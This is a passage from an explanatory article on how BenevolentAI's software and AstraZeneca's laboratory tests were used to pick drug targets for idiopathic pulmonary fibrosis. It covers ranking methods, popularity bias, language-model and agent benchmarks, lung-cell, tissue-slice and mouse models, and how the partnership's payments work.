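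These figures are still far above chance. For rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints, 73 therapeutic relationships with genes first appeared between 2006 and 2010. Rosalind ranked 8 of the 73 genes in its top 500, and 7 of those 8 had no earlier published link to the disease. But recall halved for relationships that appeared more than five years after the training data ended. Rosalind was best at predicting discoveries that other scientists would soon make, which is a drawback for a company that wants to find targets well before its competitors.

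Paliwal and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate targets that had succeeded in clinical trials from those that had failed. They added trial results to the training data and computed a "clinical trial success" score. Successful targets scored significantly higher on this score, with a median of 0.05 against 0.02. The "therapeutic relationship" scores, which Rosalind uses to rank targets, did not differ significantly. A high rank in Rosalind therefore meant that a gene resembled others with a published role in treating the disease, but it was a poor guide to whether a drug would work in patients.

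### Testing Rosalind's list on arthritis cells

The researchers then tested some of Rosalind's predictions for rheumatoid arthritis in the laboratory. Experts narrowed the top 600 genes to 55 for which a suitable compound was available to buy. The experiment used cells from one patient's joint lining. In rheumatoid arthritis, such cells release cytokines, signalling proteins that attract inflammatory cells to the joint.

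The laboratory treated the cells with each compound, then stimulated them in two ways, with the inflammatory protein TNF-alpha and a synthetic molecule that imitates a virus, and measured six cytokines. The researchers discarded 25 compounds that seemed toxic at the highest dose. Of the remaining 30, 14 cut at least two cytokines by more than half under some condition, and 5 did so at lower doses with both stimuli. The five corresponding genes were MYLK, BDKRB2, AGTR2, FGFR2 and RPS6KA3, of which only MYLK was largely unexplored in rheumatoid arthritis.

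Five out of 55 is a success rate of 9%, which the researchers compared favourably with about 1% in two other studies. Those studies used different methods and definitions of success, so the comparison isn't very informative. A better one would have included genes from the bottom of Rosalind's list, or genes that experts had picked without it. Without either group, it's unclear how much of the success came from the ranking and how much from the experts who chose 55 genes out of 600. A compound can also act on proteins other than its intended target, so even a clear effect on the cells doesn't prove that the predicted gene was responsible.

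### Ranking from sentences

Scientists can't trace Rosalind's scores to particular papers, because each score is computed from hundreds of learned numbers with no individual meaning. If an unfamiliar gene ranks near the top, they can't see why. Retrieve to Explain was an attempt to solve this problem.

A user enters a sentence with a gap, such as "[blank] is a promising drug target for the treatment of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis". The software has a collection of 160 million sentences from scientific papers. Each sentence mentions at least one gene, with the gene's name blanked out. For each of 19,176 genes, the software retrieves the 64 sentences about that gene closest in meaning to the query. A second model then estimates how likely it is that the gap in the query and the gaps in the 64 sentences stand for the same gene. The software ranks the genes by this estimate.

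Patel and colleagues used ordinary sentences from papers to train the second model to tell whether retrieved evidence belonged to the gene missing from a sentence or to a gene picked at random. Each case made up half of the examples. The training data did not include a list of successful drug targets, and the model can't identify a famous gene by name.

Because the score depends only on the retrieved sentences, the software can divide the credit among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose a gene scores 0.1 with no evidence, 0.5 with sentence 1 alone, 0.3 with sentence 2 alone and 0.6 with both. Sentence 1 adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Sentence 2 adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its value is 0.15. The two values and the starting 0.1 add up to the full score of 0.6. With 64 sentences, there are far too many possible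 orders to try them all, so the software averages over 200 of them.

This lets a scientist find and remove bad evidence. In one example, the gene MAP3K1 got a high score for chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia largely because of a sentence that recommended it as a target in "CML". That abbreviation normally means chronic myeloid leukaemia, a different disease. Such mistakes are much harder to spot once a model has turned a knowledge graph into vectors.

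### Predicting which trials succeed

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 5,671 gene-disease pairs that companies had tried in mid-stage or late-stage trials. Of these, 1,449 had succeeded and 4,222 had failed. The drugs all dated from 2005 or later, and the model could use only papers from before 2005. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

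The researchers compared the model with a genetics baseline, which scored each gene-disease pairing by how closely the disease matched a condition with a known genetic link to the gene.

| Method | Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics baseline | Genetic links | 0.545 |
| Number of times papers mention the gene | Papers | 0.561 |
| Average similarity of the 64 sentences to the query | Papers | 0.623 |
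| Retrieve to Explain | Genetic links, written as sentences | 0.579 |
| Retrieve to Explain | Papers | 0.632 |
| Retrieve to Explain | Both | 0.633 |
| Retrieve to Explain, after removing irrelevant evidence | Both | 0.638 |

Retrieve to Explain clearly beat the genetics baseline, but a score of 0.633 means it still put more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order. It was also only slightly better than averaging the similarity of the sentences, a method with no second model. The main benefit of the more elaborate system seems to be its explanations. For the last row of the table, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 check the 20,000 most influential pieces of evidence and removed those it judged irrelevant. The gain was small but statistically significant.

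The genetics baseline did badly partly because many diseases have little genetic data. IPF has a good deal, so a fairer comparison for it includes only diseases with at least one relevant genetic link. On those diseases, the baseline rose to 0.588 and Retrieve to Explain reached 0.647. Among the same diseases, the 500 pairings that genetics rated highest succeeded 1.98 times as often as the remaining pairings. For Retrieve to Explain using papers alone, its top 500 succeeded 2.17 times as often as the rest, and the margins of error for the two methods overlapped.

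The list of failures is imperfect. The researchers counted a pairing as a failure if companies had stopped work on it before seeking approval, but companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons or because a particular compound was poor.

### The pull of well-studied genes

While the partnership was under way, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues at AstraZeneca documented a serious fault in graph-based rankings in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2021). They trained link prediction models on Hetionet, a public graph with about 47,000 entities and 2.2 million relations. For all 137 diseases in the graph, the more relations a gene had, the higher it ranked. The team found the same pattern with five scoring formulas and in two other graphs.

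The gene UBC was the most extreme case. It carries the instructions for ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to other proteins to mark them for destruction. UBC had almost 10,000 relations in Hetionet, only one of them to a disease, yet it ranked in the top 100 for every disease. It would make a poor target, since interfering with it would disrupt cells throughout the body. Its rank also depended heavily on which graph was used. For Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, a rare eye disease, it ranked 23rd in Hetionet and 3,329th in another public graph where it stood out less.

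Bonner and colleagues also took the gene that ranked last for breast cancer, which had a single relation, and added random relations to it. With enough of them, the gene rose to near the top of the list. The toy example above suggests that this happens because each recorded relation pushes a gene's vector towards higher scores. A gene with thousands of relations gets thousands of pushes, some of which raise its score for unrelated diseases.

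This bias can make a model look better than it is. Most of the hidden relations in a typical test involve well-connected genes, so a model that favours those genes will find many of the relations. When Bonner and colleagues separated the results by number of relations, the correct genes with more than 1,000 ranked about 300th on average, while those with fewer than 200 ranked about 4,350th. *BioBLP* (2023) reports that half of the entities in another biomedical graph had six relations or fewer, but the few with many relations dominated the average test score. One remedy is to publish separate results for obscure genes. Another is to compare every model with a simple count of how much each gene has been studied, which the main Rosalind comparison didn't include.

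Developers can also correct the ranking itself. Patel and colleagues subtract part of a gene's popularity from its score:

corrected score = log P(gene | query) − c × log P(gene)

The first term is the probability of the gene given the query, and the second is based on how often papers mention the gene at all. The user sets c between 0, for no correction, and 1, for a full correction. Suppose a famous gene has a probability of 2% for the query and accounts for 1% of all gene mentions, while an obscure gene has a probability of 0.4% and accounts for 0.01% of mentions. With no correction, the famous gene ranks higher. Setting c to 0.5 amounts to dividing each probability by the square root of the gene's share of mentions, which gives 0.2 for the famous gene and 0.4 for the obscure one, so the obscure gene ranks higher.

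A correction was needed because the most-studied gene had about 2 million mentions in the training sentences, while each of the 10,000 least-studied genes had fewer than 1,000. Patel and colleagues chose a value of 0.5 for the correction after testing the model on sentences with a missing gene. In a test on papers from 2022 that gave every gene equal weight, the correction raised the share of answers in the top ten from 26.0% to 29.5%. On a random sample of sentences, where well-studied genes are most common, it lowered the share from 52.3% to 50.0%.

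Other researchers have tried different fixes. *Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations* (2022) describes a model with a separate term for how well connected a gene is. Users can turn this term up or down when making a query, and turning it down for breast cancer brought up little-studied genes with plausible links to the disease, such as DTX3. *BioBLP* added written descriptions of diseases to the graph so that a model could also learn about diseases with few relations.

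The correction can also go too far, because a gene's popularity is partly informative. Scientists may have written a lot about a gene because it takes part in many diseases, which makes it more likely than average to matter in another. In the test on clinical trials, counting mentions alone did slightly better than the genetics baseline.

Bonner and colleagues published their findings ten months before AstraZeneca selected the third IPF target, so the company knew about the problem by then. Neither partner has said whether the IPF search corrected for it.

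### Well supported or novel

Even with a perfect correction, a company would find it difficult to choose between novelty and strong evidence. Competitors are most likely to be working already on the genes with the most evidence for a role in IPF, while a gene that nobody has considered has less evidence and is more likely to be the wrong target.

Rosalind's arthritis experiment leaned towards safer targets. Paliwal and colleagues stopped at the top 600 genes because the next stretch of the list had more than ten genes in a row with no published evidence, which they took as a sign that the predictions were getting weaker. Stopping there was a sensible way to save laboratory time, but it also excluded the part of the list where the most original targets, if any, would be.

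Indirect evidence can give a target a solid biological basis even if few people have connected the gene to the disease. One of Patel and colleagues' examples is CD6, which scored well for rheumatoid arthritis. The best evidence for it came from sentences about its role in processes central to the disease. The "novel" IPF targets may have been supported in the same way.

Novelty is also hard to measure. The obvious check is to count the papers that mention both the gene and the disease. *CLADE* (2026) found that similar counts for drugs and diseases mostly reflect how much researchers study the disease. Since IPF is rare, many genes will have few papers linking them to it, whether or not anyone has considered them as targets.

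### Language models and agents

General-purpose language models can now rank targets too, but testing them raises a new form of the leakage problem. A model's training data may include reports of a successful target, so a correct answer may be recalled rather than predicted. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), from Queen Mary University of London and the drug company Recursion, tried to separate recall from prediction. They asked six openly available models which targets would enter their first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year.

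The test covered 6,394 first trials between 2021 and 2026. For each trial, the researchers mixed the real target with ten other proteins that companies had already tried in related diseases, so the wrong answers were plausible. They compared the models with a simple rule that ranked each protein by the number of related diseases in which companies had already tested it.

| What the ranking used | AUROC |
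|---|---|
| The simple count of past trials | 0.75 |
| A language model with short descriptions of the protein and disease | 0.72–0.77 |
| The same, with graph evidence from before the year in question | 0.72–0.78 |
| The same, with evidence from the newest graph | 0.75–0.94 |

On their own, the models did about as well as the simple count. Their scores barely changed for trials that began after their training data ended, so the scores probably did not come from memorization. Evidence from before the trial added very little. Scores were high with the newest graph, which contained, for most of the correct answers, a record of the trial the model was supposed to predict.

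Siu and colleagues recommend putting a date limit on the evidence as well as on the answers. They point out that TargetBench, a 2026 benchmark that includes some of the most advanced language models, has neither limit and checks its rankings against targets already in clinical development. The same is true of a 2025 study that ranked targets for Alzheimer's disease with a language model that could search the live web. Models may score well on such tests partly by looking up the answers.

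The results were weakest for respiratory and cardiovascular diseases, which is discouraging for IPF, though each area had few trials. The models were also fairly modest by the standards of late 2026 and had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, so stronger models might do better. However, the test measures how well a method predicts what companies will try, which is different from what will help patients. Genetic evidence predicted companies' choices no better than chance, because fewer than 1% of the proteins entering trials had a previously recorded genetic link to the disease.

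Some newer systems are agents, language models that carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as writing and running code to analyse data. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Biomni, a general biomedical agent, is now the basis of a commercial tool for prioritising targets. Another, the Virtual Biotech, used more than 37,000 agents to annotate the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials.

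To test nine agents, Margolis and colleagues simulated 20 studies of heart disease, each with the genes, blood proteins and medical records of 54,000 imaginary participants. In each study, between zero and six proteins drove the disease, and others only appeared to. The proteins had anonymous labels, so an agent could not rely on anything it had read. It had to decide how to measure the disease, find the proteins responsible, and work out whether a drug should raise or lower them. It also had a limited budget for virtual experiments.

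Anthropic's Opus 5 came first with 39.98 points out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.38. Both found 64% of the true drivers on average, a good result for a search through thousands of proteins. The agents could do most of the individual analyses, but none could reliably recognise the proteins that only looked like causes. A drug company that followed up every protein on an agent's list would therefore spend part of its laboratory budget on false leads. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores may be out of date.

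## Choosing from the list and testing in the laboratory

Once the software has ranked the genes, scientists review the top-ranked ones by hand, test the best candidates in the laboratory, and propose those that pass as drug projects. BenevolentAI (2021) described scientists from the two companies "working side-by-side" on this. The details for the third IPF target are secret, but AstraZeneca's researchers have published tests of other ideas for treating IPF, as well as the criteria the company uses to judge projects. These show what checks a target selected in October 2022 probably had to pass.

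### The scientists' review

Reviewers need a plausible account of what the gene does in the disease. In the usual explanation of IPF, something repeatedly injures the lining of the air sacs and the repair goes wrong. Fibroblasts then turn into myofibroblasts, a form that contracts and lays down large amounts of collagen. The signalling protein TGF-beta drives much of this change (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*). When it binds to a receptor on the fibroblast, it activates the proteins SMAD2 and SMAD3, which help switch on genes for collagen and contractile fibres. The role of a gene in this pathway is easy to explain, but for a less familiar gene, reviewers may have to read a good deal before they can say how it might matter and whether a drug should raise or lower its activity.

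They also consider druggability, the chance that a drug can bind to the protein and change what it does. Most pills contain small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. SMAD3 is central to scarring, but it works by attaching to DNA and other proteins, and has no obvious pocket for a small molecule. Other types of drug can sometimes work without one. Antibodies can block proteins outside cells, and short strands of RNA can stop a cell from making a protein. In 2022, BenevolentAI extended its software to look for targets better suited to these other types of drug.

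Selectivity is a drug's ability to act on its target without also hitting similar proteins. The enzyme Src, which takes part in scarring, belongs to a family of nine enzymes that cells use to grow, move and attach to their surroundings. *Saracatinib, a Selective Src Kinase Inhibitor, Blocks Fibrotic Responses in Preclinical Models* (Ahangari, Becker and colleagues, 2022) lists all nine. A compound designed for one member of such a family may well block several.

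Even a drug that acts only on its target can do harm if healthy tissue needs that target. For example, stem cells in the air sacs use a set of signals called Wnt to renew the lining, so a drug that blocked Wnt to reduce scarring might also hinder repair. *Silencing Heat Shock Protein 47 (HSP47) in Fibrogenic Precision-Cut Lung Slices* recommends targets that are largely confined to diseased tissue and contribute enough to the disease to be worth blocking.

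Finally, reviewers check for rival programmes and patents. *Patent analysis is increasingly shaping AI-driven target and drug candidate selection*, an article by the law firm Foley, summarises a recent review in which Pun and colleagues recommend weighing patents, competitors and commercial prospects alongside druggability and safety before any experiment. Foley adds that AI makes it harder to decide when to commit to one idea, because new ones arrive so quickly.

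In 2022, BenevolentAI launched a tool for assessing "target progressibility", which covers druggability, selectivity, competitors and patents. The partners may have used it on the third IPF target, but the target was probably already in AstraZeneca's laboratories for much of that year.

This kind of review can work against novel targets because it favors proteins with known structures, existing compounds and good safety records, which are mostly proteins that many scientists have studied. In BenevolentAI's arthritis experiment, the experts kept only genes for which they could buy a suitable compound.

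### A candidate that looked good on paper

The signalling protein interleukin-33 (IL-33) would have passed most of these checks. Cells store it in the nucleus and release it when they are damaged or die. It then binds to a receptor called ST2 on other cells and sets off inflammation and repair.

Several research groups had found high levels of IL-33 in lung tissue, lung fluid or breath samples from IPF patients. Mice bred without ST2 developed less scarring after a lung injury, as did mice given antibodies against IL-33. Extra IL-33 made the scarring worse. Because IL-33 acts outside cells, an antibody could reach it. A knowledge graph would contain many relations between IL-33 and lung fibrosis, so a link prediction model would probably rank it highly.

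A team from the University of Nottingham, AstraZeneca and other institutions suspected that the mouse results were misleading, because all the earlier studies had interfered with IL-33 before or during the inflammation that precedes scarring. The team tested IL-33 again in fibroblasts, slices of human lung and mice, and published the results in *The IL-33:ST2 axis is unlikely to play a central fibrogenic role* (Stephenson, Porte and colleagues, 2023). All three models are common in IPF research, but most possible treatments have been tested in only one, usually the mouse, according to *Exploring Animal Models That Resemble Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

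### Switching off a gene in lung cells

The most direct way to test a gene is to disable it in a relevant cell and see what changes. Scientists can silence it with short strands of RNA that destroy its messages before the cell can use them to make protein. This usually lowers the amount of protein without eliminating it. They can also use CRISPR to damage the gene itself. A guide RNA leads the enzyme Cas9 to a chosen stretch of DNA, Cas9 cuts it, and the cell's imperfect repair often leaves the gene unable to make a working protein.

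*Highly efficient gene inactivation by adenoviral CRISPR/Cas9 in human primary cells* describes a test of this kind on SMAD3. The researchers used viruses to carry Cas9 and a guide into normal human lung fibroblasts, and several days later added TGF-beta to turn the cells into myofibroblasts. They measured ACTA2, a protein in the contractile fibres of myofibroblasts. TGF-beta alone raised ACTA2 strongly. Disabling SMAD3 brought it down almost to the background level, while a control guide had no such effect. Three different SMAD3 guides all lowered ACTA2, so an accidental cut elsewhere in the DNA is an unlikely explanation.

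AstraZeneca was running similar experiments on a large scale by 2021. Labroots' *Arrayed Functional Genomics Screens for Identification and Validation of Drug Targets* (2021) contains the abstract of a talk by the company's functional genomics group, which had built a system that could disable every gene in the genome. In an arrayed screen, scientists disable a different gene in each well of a plate and use automated microscopes to observe the effect on the cells. The group had used such screens on human lung fibroblasts to look for IPF targets. The abstract mentions confirmed hits but doesn't name the genes or give any numbers.

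AstraZeneca could therefore find IPF targets without BenevolentAI's platform. It could also have used the same equipment to test the platform's candidates, although neither company has confirmed this.

Gene editing can make a target look better than it is. A drug rarely shuts a protein down completely, so deleting the gene may have a stronger effect than any drug could. Cells also make less ACTA2 when they are dying, so a gene that every cell needs can look like an excellent target unless scientists count the surviving cells.

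A good target can also fail a test in fibroblasts because it acts in a different type of cell. Many of the genes linked to IPF may matter mainly in the lining of the airways and air sacs, so removing them from fibroblasts might do nothing. Lining cells are harder to edit by the usual methods, but *Highly scalable arrayed CRISPR mediated gene silencing* (2023) describes an automated process that uses electric pulses to get Cas9 into them.

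What researchers measure in these cells also matters. *Genome-wide CRISPR/Cas9 screening identifies key profibrotic regulators of TGF-β1-induced epithelial-mesenchymal transformation* describes a search for genes that help lining cells become more like fibroblasts. But Tian and colleagues cite a mouse study in which researchers labelled lining cells and found that none became myofibroblasts. A gene that controls this change in a dish may therefore have little to do with where scar tissue comes from.

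### Turning fibroblasts into scar-forming cells

The SMAD3 experiment used a standard test, the fibroblast-to-myofibroblast transition assay, which works as easily with a drug as with an edited gene. Scientists treat the fibroblasts, add TGF-beta, and measure how far the cells change. *Enhancing throughput and robustness of the fibroblast to myofibroblast transition assay* (2025) reports that a version run by liquid-handling robots gave reproducible results with acceptable variation between donors, so companies can use it to compare compounds from different IPF projects.

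Stephenson and colleagues added either TGF-beta or IL-33 to fibroblasts from two people with IPF and two without. TGF-beta raised the activity of the ACTA2 and collagen genes, but IL-33 had no effect on either over 24 hours. The researchers then looked for ST2, the IL-33 receptor, in fibroblasts from seven donors and found none, although they found it in immune cells and blood vessel cells using the same method. Some other groups have reported that fibroblasts respond to IL-33, but cells without the receptor would have no obvious way to detect it.

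The experiment also suggested why IPF patients have so much IL-33. TGF-beta made fibroblasts produce more of it, with a peak after eight hours. The high levels in scarred lungs may therefore be a result of scarring and not a cause. A knowledge graph entry such as "IL-33, has raised levels in, IPF" would be correct and still lead researchers to a poor target.

Because the test starts with TGF-beta, it favours targets involved in TGF-beta signalling. SMAD3 was therefore almost certain to pass, while a good target that works in another way could fail. The test also usually begins with ordinary fibroblasts and measures whether a treatment stops them from becoming myofibroblasts. Patients already have myofibroblasts and scar tissue by the time they see a doctor, so a treatment may have to reverse that change. ACTA2 is also an imperfect measure, since Tian and colleagues found that no single marker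 identifies all the harmful fibroblasts. Some fibroblasts seem to protect the lung, at least in animals.

A drug that helps patients can also fail the test. When Ahangari and colleagues compared three drugs in TGF-beta-treated fibroblasts, pirfenidone had no effect on the changes in the cells' shape and contractile fibres. A company that relied on this measurement alone would have rejected pirfenidone.

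### Slices of living lung

Fibroblasts in a dish lack the other cells that surround them in the lung. To study fibroblasts among those cells, researchers cut thin slices of fresh human lung and keep them alive in nutrient fluid for several days. They get diseased tissue from patients having surgery such as a transplant, and healthier tissue from around tumours that surgeons have removed. A slice contains air sacs, small airways, blood vessels and immune cells in roughly their natural arrangement.

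Lung slices can reproduce some of the unusual cells found in patients. In *Single cell perturbation in human precision cut lung slices*, Lang and Gote-Schniering treated slices to imitate early scarring and measured gene activity in individual cells. According to a summary in *Science and Research*, from the German Center for Lung Research (DZL), the treatment produced basaloid cells similar to those in diseased lungs, and the evidence suggested they came from cells lining the air sacs. Anti-scarring drugs had very different effects on different cell types, which a test on fibroblasts alone would miss.

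Some plausible targets fail at this stage. Cells need the protein HSP47 to fold collagen properly, so removing it should reduce scarring, but researchers who silenced it in tissue slices reported a "surprising lack of effects".

Stephenson and colleagues rested their slices for four days and then treated them daily with IL-33 or TGF-beta until day seven. IL-33 did not raise the activity of three scarring genes, but the team had tissue from only six donors, two of them with IPF, which weakens this evidence. Even TGF-beta, which should have caused a clear response because it is the strongest known trigger of scarring, produced only small increases that were not statistically significant. The experiment might therefore also have missed a real but smaller effect of IL-33.

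Lung slices have other limits. They have no blood supply, so they can't show what happens when immune cells arrive from elsewhere in the body. They survive for days, which is too short to follow a disease like IPF that develops over years. Tissue from transplant patients also comes from the end of the disease, when there may be little working lung left for a drug to protect.

### The bleomycin mouse

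Bleomycin is a cancer drug that can scar the lungs. Researchers put a dose into a mouse's airways, wait for scar tissue to form, and test whether a treatment reduces it. They usually measure hydroxyproline, an amino acid found mainly in collagen, and score the damage under a microscope. An American Thoracic Society panel considers this the best-characterised animal model for testing IPF treatments, according to *Molecular Pathogenesis of Pulmonary Fibrosis, with Focus on Pathways Related to TGF-β*.

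According to *Highly Calibrated Relationship Between Bleomycin Concentrations and Facets of the Active Phase*, inflammation peaks about 7 days after the dose, and scarring develops from about day 10 to day 21, peaking around day 14. A treatment given early enough to calm the inflammation can therefore prevent scars without affecting scar tissue itself, but patients start treatment long after that stage.

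*Exploring Animal Models That Resemble Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* counts more than 500 bleomycin studies over 35 years that reported benefits from new compounds. Fewer than 5% started treatment later than day 7.

| Study | Treatment | State of the lungs at the start |
|---|---|---|
| More than 95% of published bleomycin studies | Started by day 7 | Injury and inflammation |
| Ahangari and colleagues, Src | Days 10–28 | Scars beginning to form |
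| Stephenson and colleagues, IL-33 | Days 14–28 | Scarring near its peak |

Stephenson and colleagues gave mice a decoy version of the ST2 receptor, supplied by AstraZeneca, that binds IL-33 before it can reach cells. They dosed the mice every three days and measured hydroxyproline, a marker of scarring, in groups of six to eight. The decoy did not reduce the scarring, although it reached the lungs and lowered the number of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in the lung fluid. This suggests that the decoy blocked IL-33, and that IL-33 contributes to inflammation but does little to maintain scars. The researchers concluded that blocking IL-33 was unlikely to work better than existing IPF drugs, but might still help patients whose lungs suddenly become inflamed.

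The result is persuasive but not conclusive. Patients have raised levels of IL-33, but the untreated bleomycin mice had no detectable increase on day 28, so the decoy may have had little to block. Also, no group in the study received the decoy early. The evidence that timing explains the result would be much stronger if early treatment had reduced scarring and late treatment had not.

The model has problems that later dosing can't fix. The mice's scars often heal by themselves, which scars in IPF never do. They also form in a different pattern, since IPF concentrates at the base and outer edges of the lungs, as *Persistent microbial infections and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* points out. Repeated doses and older mice match IPF more closely, but most researchers have used young animals, and many did not hide from the people scoring the results which mice had been treated.

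Still, bleomycin studies, including some that began treatment early, helped take both nintedanib and pirfenidone into trials. A good result in these mice is therefore some evidence in a compound's favor, but hundreds of compounds have had one and few have become IPF drugs.

### Combining the tests

Every laboratory model gives some wrong results, so a finding that holds up in several is more convincing. Suppose a list of 50 candidates includes 5 good targets, and a test passes 80% of good targets and 10% of bad ones. On average, it would pass 4 good targets and 4.5 bad ones, so fewer than half of the candidates that passed would be worth pursuing. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave an average of 3.2 good targets and 0.45 bad ones, so almost 90% of the remaining candidates would be good.

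This works only if the two tests have unrelated errors. If researchers treat both fibroblasts and lung slices with TGF-beta, the two tests will tend to produce the same false positives. A mouse model in which inflammation precedes fibrosis is prone to a different kind of error, which is one reason to include it.

Ahangari and colleagues used all three models to test saracatinib, a drug that a computer had suggested. Saracatinib blocks Src, and AstraZeneca originally developed it for cancer. The researchers measured how each of 32 compounds changed gene activity in two lines of cancer cells, then looked for opposite patterns among more than 700 patterns of gene activity from human diseases. Saracatinib's effects were roughly the reverse of the pattern in IPF.

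In fibroblasts, saracatinib reduced the activity of several scarring genes at least as much as the approved drugs nintedanib or pirfenidone. The team also tested the three drugs in mice with lung scarring caused by either bleomycin or a virus that makes the lungs produce TGF-beta. Saracatinib again matched or beat the other two. It also reduced signs of scarring in human lung slices, but the team compared these only with untreated slices.

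This evidence is stronger than that in most IPF studies because it includes comparisons with approved drugs and treatment that began after inflammation had peaked. It still depends heavily on TGF-beta, and the ranking of the three drugs depends on the doses the researchers chose. Pirfenidone performed poorly in fibroblasts even though it is an approved drug, so outperforming an approved drug in a dish may not mean doing better in a patient.

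### The 5R framework

AstraZeneca judges its projects on more than laboratory results, using criteria called the 5R framework. It drew up the framework after reviewing its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010, when its research was less productive than the industry average. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) sets out the five factors that the review found most important. For a new IPF target, they would mean roughly the following.

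| Factor | Question for an IPF target | What a company can know before it has a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | Does changing this protein change the disease? | Genetics and laboratory models give partial evidence |
| Right tissue | Will enough of the drug reach the scarred lung and act there? | Where the protein is found, but not how a drug will behave |
| Right safety | Can patients tolerate the drug for years? | What healthy tissues use the protein for |
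| Right patient | Who is most likely to benefit, and can doctors identify them? | Sometimes a genetic or blood marker |
| Right commercial potential | Will it be enough better than existing treatments? | The competition, but not the drug's benefit |

In October 2022, the drugs available for IPF were two branded treatments and a recently introduced generic, according to Endpoints News. A new treatment would therefore have to justify its price against a cheaper alternative.

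The 2014 paper adds a sixth factor, the right culture, in which people make good decisions on the other five. AstraZeneca later called this "truth seeking". Scientists whose careers depend on a project have a reason to design experiments that it will pass. The team in the IL-33 study did the opposite by starting treatment late, when the target was most likely to fail.

By AstraZeneca's own figures, the share of its candidate drugs that successfully completed phase III, the large trials that usually precede approval, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The framework may well have contributed, but the figures can't show how much.

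AstraZeneca had no comparison group that continued with the old approach. The mix of diseases and types of drug may have changed between the two periods, and the science did change, with better genetic data and gene editing. The company also started from an unusually bad period, and very poor results tend to improve somewhat even without a new policy. Five years is a short time for a drug to go from candidate to the end of phase III, so the later figure may be based on few drugs that completed the process. A company can also raise its success rate by taking fewer risks, which doesn't necessarily produce more medicines. The people who reported the improvement were all AstraZeneca employees and shareholders.

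The figures also start from the point when a company has chosen a specific compound as a candidate drug. The third IPF target was at a much earlier stage, so the 19% can't be used as its chance of success.

### What portfolio entry means

After a target enters the portfolio, biologists usually start by building a test that measures the protein's activity. Chemists run many compounds through it and pick a few that work. They modify these repeatedly until one is potent, selective and stable enough to use in the body. The company then names the best one as a candidate drug and prepares it for a first trial.

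BenevolentAI's own drugs give some idea of the pace. Its 2022 results list 15 named programmes and more than ten exploratory ones. Three of these reached lead optimisation that year, the stage at which chemists refine their best compounds. In July 2022, with most of the chemistry done, the company named a brain tumour compound, BEN-28010, as a candidate. It thought the compound could be ready for a first trial in 2024, about two years later.

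Validation continues throughout this period. A selective compound is often a better test of a target than gene editing, because it shows what partial blocking does and scientists can start and stop treatment at will. If the first good compound has no effect in diseased lung tissue, the company can drop the project before it has spent much. AstraZeneca's decision to add the target to its portfolio therefore means that it thought this next round of work was a better use of the money than the alternatives.

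### What is known about the third target

When BenevolentAI announced the third IPF target, it said that the partners had found it with the platform and that AstraZeneca had selected it. The phrase "experimentally validated by AstraZeneca" comes from the December 2021 announcement of the first IPF target, although BenevolentAI later described the third as validated too.

"Validated" can mean almost anything in this context. One silenced gene and a fall in ACTA2 would qualify, and so would a full set of experiments like those on saracatinib. To judge the third target, an outside scientist would need to know:

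- which cells AstraZeneca used, and how many IPF patients they came from;
- whether different ways of altering the target, such as several CRISPR guides and a compound, gave the same result;
- how large the effect was compared with nintedanib and pirfenidone in the same experiment;
- whether it reversed existing scarring or only prevented new scarring, and whether the benefit lasted after treatment stopped;
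- whether it also appeared in lung tissue from patients, and in an experiment that didn't depend on TGF-beta;
- in any mouse study, when treatment began, how many animals there were, and whether the people scoring the results knew which had received it;
- what altering the target did to healthy cells.

The laboratory tests may not have been independent of the prediction. Maria Belvisi of AstraZeneca said in the 2021 announcement that the collaboration had used machine learning to combine the scientific literature with "our in-house experiments". If those experiments included the company's fibroblast screens, a gene could have ranked highly because it did well in them, and passing a very similar fibroblast test afterwards would add little evidence.

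The most useful missing figure is how many of the platform's other candidates AstraZeneca tested and rejected. If 3 out of 10 passed, the ranking was probably very good, but if 3 out of 300 passed, most of the selection happened in AstraZeneca's laboratories, and experts working without the platform might have picked genes that did just as well.

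## The payment, and what followed it

BenevolentAI's accounts suggest that the undisclosed milestone payment for the third IPF target was less than £800,000 and probably less than £550,000. That was a small part of what AstraZeneca paid for the partnership, and it made little difference to the finances of BenevolentAI, which lost about £95 million that year before one-off costs.

### How the contract pays

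According to BenevolentAI, the 2019 agreement and the 2022 extension had similar terms, with four kinds of payment:

- an upfront payment on signing, which doesn't depend on what the search finds;
- research funding while the search is under way;
- milestone payments for agreed steps in discovery, development and sales;
- tiered royalties, a share of a drug's sales at a rate that changes as sales grow.

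Selecting a target for the portfolio is a discovery milestone. Development milestones in such contracts often include the first dose given to a volunteer or the approval of a drug, and commercial ones depend on annual sales passing a certain level. The partners have not published their list of milestones or the royalty rates. To use invented figures, if the rate were 3% on the first £500 million of annual sales and 5% on anything above that, a drug with sales of £800 million would earn BenevolentAI £30 million for the year, with £15 million coming from each part.

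The upfront payment and research funding compensate BenevolentAI for its work even if every target fails. The milestones and royalties depend on results, so AstraZeneca doesn't pay a high price for a target before anyone knows whether a drug against it will work.

Under the contract, AstraZeneca alone decides whether and how to develop a drug against a target it has selected. Odyssey Acquisition, the shell company that BenevolentAI merged with to list its shares, warned investors about this in its *Addendum to the Shareholder Circular* (2022). If AstraZeneca dropped the third IPF target to save money, BenevolentAI would normally earn nothing more from it, even if the biology was sound.

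### When a payment becomes revenue

Readers need to know how BenevolentAI records its income to work out the size of a milestone payment from its accounts, because the revenue it reports in a year can be quite different from the money it receives.

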